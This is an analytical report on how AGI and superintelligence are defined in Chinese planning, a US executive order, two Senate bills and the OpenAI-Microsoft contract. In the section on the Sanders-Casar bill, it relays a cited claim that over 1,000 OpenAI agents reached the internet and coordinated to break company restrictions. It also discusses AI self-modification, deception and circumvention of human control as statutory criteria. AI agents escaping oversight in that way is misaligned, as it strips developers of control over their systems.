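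### One Chinese term, two English ones

The commission's recommendation assumes a race, which raises the question of what China is racing towards. The Chinese policy term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators render the term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

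The choice matters for China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong forum discussion, reproduces the Chinese sentence from an official website. The relevant part is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general artificial intelligence development paths". In Euclera's translation, China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* translates the phrase as "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations as the English one.

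If the Chinese term is translated as "AGI", an English reader will probably conclude that the Chinese state has adopted human-level AI as a goal, whereas "general-purpose AI" makes the same sentence describe work on broadly useful models, which Chinese companies already sell. The word "towards", which has no equivalent in the Chinese, also suggests a destination that nobody has reached. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* stays closer to the original with "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

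The surrounding text supports both readings. The planners put the phrase at the end of a list of technologies such as AI agents and robots, and in the next sentence they promote "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. This suggests they were thinking of many uses. But if the phrase also meant general-purpose models, it would add little to the next sentence. "Exploring" would also be an odd verb for such models, which were already on sale.

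In a definition found by GovAI, the state-run newspaper *Economic Daily* described *tongyong rengong zhineng* as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That is more than the EU requires of a general-purpose AI model, but it includes no comparison with humans. The best reading of the plan is probably that China wants AI that is broader and more independent than today's, but has not committed itself to human-level AI.

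Analysts disagree about how important the goal is. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Trivium China thinks the cautious word "exploring" may reflect reluctance to tie national strategy to a contested concept. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner noted that the official summary of a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 mentioned neither general-purpose AI nor AGI. A top priority would probably have come up at such a session, although the plan is newer evidence.

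This ambiguity could affect the Pentagon's committee, which must assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by US adversaries. The same official Chinese document could seem to settle whether China is pursuing AGI if the translator writes "AGI", but read as industrial policy if the translator writes "general-purpose AI". Section 1535 does not define AGI, so the committee cannot look up which meaning Congress intended.

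### Trump's "Super Intelligence"

President Trump changed the US government's vocabulary again on 29 September 2026, when he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported.

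The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" the way a federal statute already defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The federal term therefore includes some of the simplest AI systems, such as programs that recommend films, as well as the broadly superhuman ones that researchers call "superintelligence".

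The legal effect is small so far. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* advises that the order changes terminology but not the scope of existing law. Section 1535 still refers to "artificial general intelligence", and so would the committee's statutory tasks. The committee's report is not a statute, however, and if the committee follows the order literally, it will have to write "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI and, since the order doesn't mention AGI, keep "artificial general intelligence" for the human-level kind. The report would then describe how Super Intelligence might one day advance to AGI, although "superintelligence" usually means something more advanced than AGI.

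The meaning may change again. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. The adviser must also consider whether the new definition should replace the statutory definition of AI, which could narrow laws that now apply to simple systems. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and on 6 December *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave only the interim definition.

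Giella found agencies mixing the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". A State Department web page, for example, calls an initiative its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence, which would roughly preserve the researchers' meaning. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence must now distinguish it from what federal agencies call "Super Intelligence".

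### The reasons officials give

Officials use the term AGI partly to plan ahead. Banks wrote to the Pentagon that many experts expect AI soon to match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. He added that nobody knows how quickly this will happen, and concluded that the department should prepare for a range of possibilities. Section 1535 is based on the same idea, since the committee's first task is to write a "proactive policy" for systems more advanced than any that exist.

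Rivalry is at least as prominent a reason for using the term. Axios (2025) reported that the U.S.-China Commission wants the United States to achieve AGI first. Both Rounds's bill and Section 1535 direct the committee to assess what adversaries are doing. Trump also cited rivalry as a reason to push ahead with "superintelligence", telling the UN that whoever wins it "wins". The White House gave a different reason for the new name, arguing in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* that "Super Intelligence" conveys what the technology can really do. This reason is closer to advertising than to foresight, and Trump used his UN speech to dismiss warnings that AI could "kill us all".

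Other officials use the term AGI to warn about national security. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon rehearse scenarios in which AGI causes an "acute national security risk or crisis", and prevent rivals from stealing the most capable systems. Banks recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025, and asked whether AI that improves AI could give one country a lasting lead.

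Banks hardly needed the word AGI to make these points. He used it twice in the letter, once to summarise Section 1535 and once, as "so-called artificial general intelligence", to ask what Chinese leaders believe. His practical questions are about things an intelligence agency could look for, such as training compute, secret data centres and how well AI systems do AI research.

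## Bills that define artificial superintelligence

Congress could leave AGI undefined in Section 1535 because only officials have to act on it. Two other bills introduced in the same Congress define artificial superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would use the definition to tell officials what to study. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, anyone who built such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years.

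### Hawley's bill: superintelligence as a subject of study

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The full text appears in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. An AI counts as artificial superintelligence if it has all of these characteristics, or "can easily be modified" to have them:

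- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The performance requirement is almost the same as the definition of AGI in Senator Rounds's bill, which also used the words "match or exceed". S. 2938 therefore does not require superintelligence to be more intelligent than AGI. A system that outperformed every living scientist but could not alter itself would not meet the definition, while one that did office work unsupervised at an ordinary human level might meet it if it could rewrite its own software to get around its operators.

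These oddities would do little harm, because no company's duties depend on the definition. The programme's staff would use it when advising Congress on whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and how the government might respond, including by nationalisation. The duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The minimum fine for refusing is $1 million a day.

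Unlike California's compute test, Hawley's does not require a model to be general, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to go through the programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a better definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

*S. 2938*, Legisletter's online record of the bill, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

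### The Sanders and Casar bill: superintelligence as a crime

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill has three main restrictions:

- a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence
- a ban on systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic"
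- a pause on advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but a provider above it has to assess risks and report to the Commission, whereas an American developer would have to stop. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the pause, although it is well below the thresholds in S. 2938 and California's SB 53.

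After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected to a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

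### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used wording close to Hawley's. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, used a narrower description.

| | S. 2938 | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
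|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds humans | Matches or exceeds humans | Exceeds humans |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that can easily be modified to qualify | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Other conditions | Must also be autonomous and potentially able to escape control by modifying itself | None | None |
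| Alternative way to qualify | None | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The wording of 3 September would have banned AGI. A system that only equalled an average employee at every desk job would match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so building it would have been a crime. The wording might also have covered systems well short of AGI. A broad range need not be a majority, so a system that matched people in 30 domains out of 100 could arguably qualify.

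The introduced bill follows the narrower wording. Stan says it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its introduction, also used "exceeds" in its report, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Under this wording, a system that only equals an average employee is not superintelligence.

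The sponsors may not have intended the change to spare AGI. On 3 September, the same day as the broader summary, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, already described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". Perhaps Sanders's staff saw little difference between the two phrases and tidied the wording later.

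### Does the new wording spare AGI?

Whether "exceeds" excludes AGI depends on which humans a system has to exceed, and none of the sponsors' descriptions specifies this. If the system is compared with specialists in each field, one at Google DeepMind's Competent AGI level only matches people and is legal. But if it is compared with a typical adult, the same system exceeds people in almost every field, and its developers could go to prison.

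Speed causes a similar problem. Suppose a system translates as well as a professional but finishes in seconds. If speed is part of "cognitive performance", the system exceeds the professional, and almost any AI that matches people in quality would exceed them too. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would then make very little practical difference.

"Most" sets a higher bar than "a broad range", but it still requires a list of domains to count. If regulators agreed on 100 domains, a system that beat people in 51 and was useless in the other 49 would count as superintelligence, while one that beat people in 50 and equalled them in the rest would not, although most people would consider it the more capable of the two. The alternative "domains or tasks", in Stan's account, also requires a choice of which to count, since a system might beat people in most domains but lose to them on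 most tasks if a few domains contained most of the tasks.

The press release of 23 September does not include the phrase "can easily be modified", but it is a short description, and the bill may still have kept the phrase. A decent reason to include it is that a company could otherwise stay within the law by selling a system with one component missing and letting customers add it. US firearms law addresses the same problem by counting a weapon as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire.

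A gunsmith can show a court how long the restoration takes, but AI developers often find out what a modification can do only by trying it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with different software around it, and a developer could hardly have predicted the exact effect. Under a criminal law with this phrase, a developer would be responsible for improvements that nobody has thought of yet, if they turned out to be easy.

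### The disempowerment test

A system can also qualify as superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, even if its abilities are narrow. Ganglani (2026), a software writer, says in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a model that can design a pathogen but is not generally smart would arguably meet this test.

That depends on the exact wording. In Stan's account of the bill, the system must be able to "plan and carry out" the destruction or disempowerment. A model that only designs pathogens can't do that, because somebody still has to make and release the pathogen. The wording in the press release of 23 September requires only "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", which fits Ganglani's example better. A more convincing example of a narrow system that meets the stricter wording is a hacking agent that could take over power grids, communications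 and military networks by itself. Such an agent might be very bad at poetry, tax law and chemistry, and nobody would call it AGI.

The summary of 3 September set a looser test, in which disempowerment included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Critics of a government often accuse each other of undermining it with propaganda, so a program that wrote persuasive political posts might have been at risk of meeting the test. The later press release mentions only overthrowing the federal government.

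The disempowerment test avoids the problem of choosing which humans to compare a system with, and it is closer to what the sponsors fear. But nobody can directly test whether a system meets it, because the only conclusive experiment would be to let the system disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to rely on partial evidence, such as how well the system hacks in a simulation, and the jury would have to judge whether those skills would enable it to disempower humanity.

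### Precursor characteristics

The ban on precursor systems may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six such characteristics. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and it counts internal use as deployment.

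The listed characteristics include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

This list seems to ban AGI, whatever "exceeds" means. AI research is cognitive work, so a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks can very probably do much of it. A company could therefore break the law by building a human-level system that is not superintelligence, because the system could automate the company's own research.

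Reason goes further and argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors asserted that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the article points out that "greatly" does not apply to "automate".

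This criticism seems right about the wording. It applies even more clearly to the capacity to deceive humans, which any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide also expected it to leave some existing chatbots legal. A court might narrow the bill by reading "deceive" to mean deceiving the system's own operators about something important. But the sponsors could write that limit into the bill, and a person facing prison should not have to rely on a judge to add it.

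### The rule against vague criminal laws

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that a vague criminal law violates this guarantee. People must be able to tell what is illegal before they act, and the law must not leave police, prosecutors and juries to set the standard themselves. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court applied the same principle to a California law that required people stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification. The Court struck it down because it let each officer decide what was good enough.

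However, a criminal law does not have to be exact. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under competition law and observed that a person's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. Reckless driving is one example. A word like "most" therefore does not by itself make a criminal law invalid.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful case for judging the Sanders and Casar bill. A federal statute imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than look at what the person had actually done. The Court found this too vague, but added that laws applying a standard of risk to real conduct are generally acceptable.

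The bill's general-ability test is safer under *Johnson* because it concerns a real system, and a jury could look at the system's results on real tests. But the bill gives no human comparator or list of domains, so two juries could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on identical results. Experts have already drawn opposite conclusions from the same results for GPT-6 Astra. A developer would have trouble knowing in advance whether a system met the test, and a prosecutor would have wide discretion over whom to charge.

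The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. If it covers more than the six listed characteristics, a jury would have to imagine a future system, decide whether it would be superintelligent and then estimate whether the present system might lead to it. This looks much like the exercise the Court rejected in *Johnson*. If the list is complete, the problem is smaller, because the jury only has to decide whether a system has one of the listed characteristics.

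A law is also less vague if it punishes only people who know what they are doing, as the Court noted in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about shops that sold drug equipment. The bill would punish certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so someone who honestly never saw the risk would not be reckless. That offers little protection to the head of an AI company, who almost certainly knows that some people think the company is close to superintelligence.

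The new department could solve much of the problem. The Court in *Hoffman Estates* also gave weight to whether a business can find out what a law means by asking the authorities. If a company had to submit its plans before development, and approval protected it from prosecution, it would know whether its planned system was lawful before spending anything on training. Until the department was ready, the pause at 10^25 operations would give large developers a clear threshold. The vague wording would pose the greatest risk to developers of smaller systems, because the pause and the approval process might not cover those systems even though they could still have a precursor characteristic.

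A court would probably not strike down the whole ban, but it might limit the ban to clear cases or remove the open-ended part of the precursor definition. The definition of superintelligence would still be poorly suited to a criminal law, since a constitutional law can leave honest people unsure what it prohibits.

### Is general ability the right thing to ban?

Reason objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is not a strong objection on its own, because many laws work that way. The sponsors compare the bill's prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is a crime even if no weapon is used. If superintelligence could disempower humanity, a law that applied only afterwards would be useless.

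The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on definition. A physicist can determine whether a device is a nuclear weapon, and inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. Nobody has an equivalent test for general intelligence. The pause is the part of the bill that most resembles nuclear regulation, because computing operations can be measured, as enrichment can.

Supporters care mainly about control. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". The bill defines a different class, which would include a brilliant system that always obeyed, even though Casar's description would not. A mediocre system that had copied itself across the internet might fit his description but fall outside the bill's definition.

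Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described one incident that the sponsors cite, saying that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Such events are a good argument for acting soon but a weaker one for setting the legal threshold at superhuman general ability, because the agents escaped control without anyone having established that they were superintelligent.

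Supporters can reply that the better a system is at planning, programming and persuasion, the harder it will be to stop if it misbehaves, and that a system that surpasses people at most things may be impossible to stop. A ban based on ability would apply before control is lost, when it can still help. This is the best case for the general-ability test, but it depends on how reliably greater ability makes a system harder to control, and it supports banning a dangerous combination of abilities more directly than banning systems that surpass people in "most domains".

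Sanders's office also argued that the bill would hold companies to their promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology became too advanced for their safeguards. But those promises apply only when safeguards are inadequate, so a company that could prove it had a superintelligent system fully under control would violate a permanent ban without breaking its promise.

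Some people inside the industry support the ban anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and supported a ban "for the foreseeable future" rather than a permanent one.

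Others share the sponsors' concern about superintelligence but disagree with their remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged the United States and China to reach an enforceable agreement. Some people in the tech industry told Casar that a mandatory pause in the United States makes no sense without such an agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply answers the case for self-regulation but doesn't address the fear that China would continue development during a US pause.

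Sanders answers the question of China by pointing out that President Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and would also use export controls. Under any such treaty, both governments would face the definitional problem, because each would have to convince the other that its most advanced system was still legal.

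Sanders has defended the bill's urgency rather than its wording. He told journalists that he would accept being called an alarmist if the alternative was to be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Someone can agree with him and still want a definition clear enough for developers to know what is illegal.

The bill was still in committee in November 2026. Like S. 2938, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes it first. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a ban would not need a comparison with humans or a list of domains, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term once without defining it.

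## AGI as a condition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

No statute yet makes a company's duties depend on whether its system is AGI, so no regulator has had to apply the term. But under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Both companies had capable lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so their experience is the best available evidence on whether AGI can work as a legal condition.

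### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes a clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. The word "pre-AGI" suggests a narrower effect: Microsoft would keep the older models but have no claim to the AGI itself. Either way, Microsoft could have paid for years of research and then lost access to the most valuable result.

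OpenAI described AGI in two different ways that year. Its public announcement of the deal described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. The contract itself used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. The contract's wording became public only when the 36-page document was an exhibit in a 2026 trial, as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reported. A system that outperformed people at most ordinary jobs without mastering any science would have met the contract's definition but not the announcement's.

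OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. That worry seems reasonable, because Futurism, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only a small part of "most economically valuable work", so such a declaration would have stretched the definition a long way. Some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

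The contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. This private ban had the same problem as a public one, because Microsoft had to know which of its projects would count as AGI.

### The profit test of 2023

The companies added a financial test when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Under what The Decoder calls the "Sufficient AGI" definition, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled, even if the AI had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the method of making the determination, which gave it some protection against overly optimistic profit projections.

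Reports give two figures for the test. The technology publication The Information, quoted by Willison, put the total for OpenAI's earliest investors at about $100 billion, and The Decoder gave $92 billion for Microsoft. The figures are probably compatible, since Microsoft was only one of the investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirmed Microsoft's figure from planning documents disclosed in court.

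Microsoft's figure was also due to rise. According to California Insider, the target would go up by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. After two such increases, and ignoring inflation, it would be:

$92 billion × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ $132 billion

If the contract used this target for the AGI test, a system could qualify in one year and an identical system fail the next.

It is less clear whether the profit test replaced the original definition or added a second route to AGI. The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits. The Decoder describes the test as an expansion of the original clause, and Futurism likewise treats "sufficient AGI" as an alternative that OpenAI could declare. A second route would have made a declaration easier, while a replacement would have made it much harder. The Decoder's more detailed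 account seems more likely to be right.

A profit test uses a quantity that accountants can measure, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as on a system's ability. If five companies built equally good human-level systems and undercut one another, they might all make less than $100 billion, while a company with a much weaker product and no rivals might reach that amount.

### The expert panel of October 2025

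OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company in 2025, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft was therefore in a strong bargaining position when the companies renegotiated. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

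Under the new terms, Microsoft would also lose less if AGI were declared. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and it could pursue AGI on its own or with others. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would face limits on training compute well above the compute used to train the leading models of the time.

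OpenAI's announcement did not specify who would choose the panel, what evidence it would examine, how long it could take or whether either company could appeal. The full agreement may have covered these points. In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed, as Willison records.

### Which provisions ended in April 2026

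The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft, a share of its revenue, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft posted the same announcement. The two official statements compare as follows:

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, whatever the technical progress |
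| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models through cloud services | Only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Compute limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |
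| Expert panel | Had to verify a declaration | Not mentioned |

The AGI conditions on payments and exclusivity ended. The journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, correctly reported that the "until AGI" condition on payments was gone. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, went further and reported that there was no longer a panel or any formal obligation to announce AGI. The official statement does not establish that the panel is gone, and the October announcement had not mentioned an obligation to announce AGI.

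The research and compute provisions probably ended too. When reporters asked about AGI in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Brockman should know, and his statement is broad enough to cover both provisions, but he was speaking at a press briefing, and neither company appears to have published the amended contract. If the research provision survived, the panel may still have a role.

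The Reuters article *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the agreement's vagueness and the sums involved made a dispute almost inevitable. The companies avoided one by removing the main conditions before OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

### A declaration in September 2026

The three methods gave the decision to different people and created different incentives:

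| | OpenAI's judgment | Profit test | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | OpenAI | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approves | The panel, after OpenAI declares AGI |
| On what evidence? | Whatever OpenAI considers relevant | Estimates of the profits the AI could generate | Not announced |
| With what incentive? | OpenAI can declare early to escape Microsoft's rights, or wait to keep its support | OpenAI gains from high estimates, Microsoft from a cautious method | The panel is supposed to be independent, but OpenAI chooses when to involve it |
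| What appeal exists? | A lawsuit | A lawsuit, after an earlier chance to reject the method | None announced |

If OpenAI had declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI when it released the model on 3 September 2026, it could have claimed immediately, under the original clause, that Astra was outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft could then have sued, and OpenAI's own executives would have been useful witnesses for Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term" days before Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached it, according to *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

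Microsoft could also have asked for the results of GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the safety document, although no other OpenAI test is as close to the charter's definition. A high score would not have settled whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because GDPval consists of single tasks rather than jobs that last for months. A judge might have avoided that question, because US courts usually expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. The case could then have depended on whether OpenAI honestly believed its declaration.

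Even an honest declaration of AGI needs a date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. That answer is sensible for a gradual process, but a licence that excludes AGI must either cover or exclude each of those models.

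OpenAI would have struggled to meet the profit test. It had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Particle News, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) reports that its operations were not yet bringing in more cash than it spent. If the 20% increase applied to the whole $132 billion target, the target would grow by about $26 billion in the next year, twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI could still have argued that Astra was *capable* of earning enough in the long run, but that argument would have depended on future prices, rivals and computing costs, and very little on whether Astra was as capable as a person. The test would also have needed rewriting by September 2026, because the 2025 restructuring had given Microsoft about 27% of the company, presumably without a maximum profit.

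The panel would have had to decide whether Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The public evidence did not show that it did, so a careful panel would probably have refused to verify the declaration or asked for more tests. Without a published deadline, nobody outside the companies could have known how long that might take. OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft in the meantime.

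OpenAI could also have kept the question from reaching the panel by not declaring AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in Astra's launch materials. The October terms mentioned no way for Microsoft to start the process itself. Microsoft might have wanted to, because a declaration would have lifted the compute limits on its own work.

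When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", his remark did not affect the payments or exclusive rights that had once depended on AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Tech Trenches counted 129 days between the amended deal and this remark but declined to infer a motive, which seems right. Still, the amendment changed how much the remark was worth as evidence. A declaration before April would have been suspect because OpenAI could profit from it, but by the time Brockman spoke, the company had little at stake under the contract.

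### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, tried to bring the AGI question before a court. He alleged in his first complaint, reproduced by Reason, that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside the exclusive licence that Microsoft had obtained in September 2020. His best evidence was a statement by Microsoft's own researchers that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. But an incomplete AGI is arguably not yet an AGI, and GPT-4 was far from outperforming people at most paid work.

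Musk widened the claim in a later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. He asked the court to declare the whole licence void or, if it was valid, to declare that GPT-4, its successors GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and other next-generation models were AGI and so not covered. OpenAI and Microsoft denied that the models were AGI. OpenAI therefore had reason to argue in court that its models were not AGI, even though it could benefit under its contract with Microsoft from declaring AGI.

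No court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's case on 18 May 2026 without ruling on its merits. The jury found that he had sued too late. His other claims against Microsoft failed as a matter of law because of the findings on OpenAI, as *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long* reported. The judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to DW.

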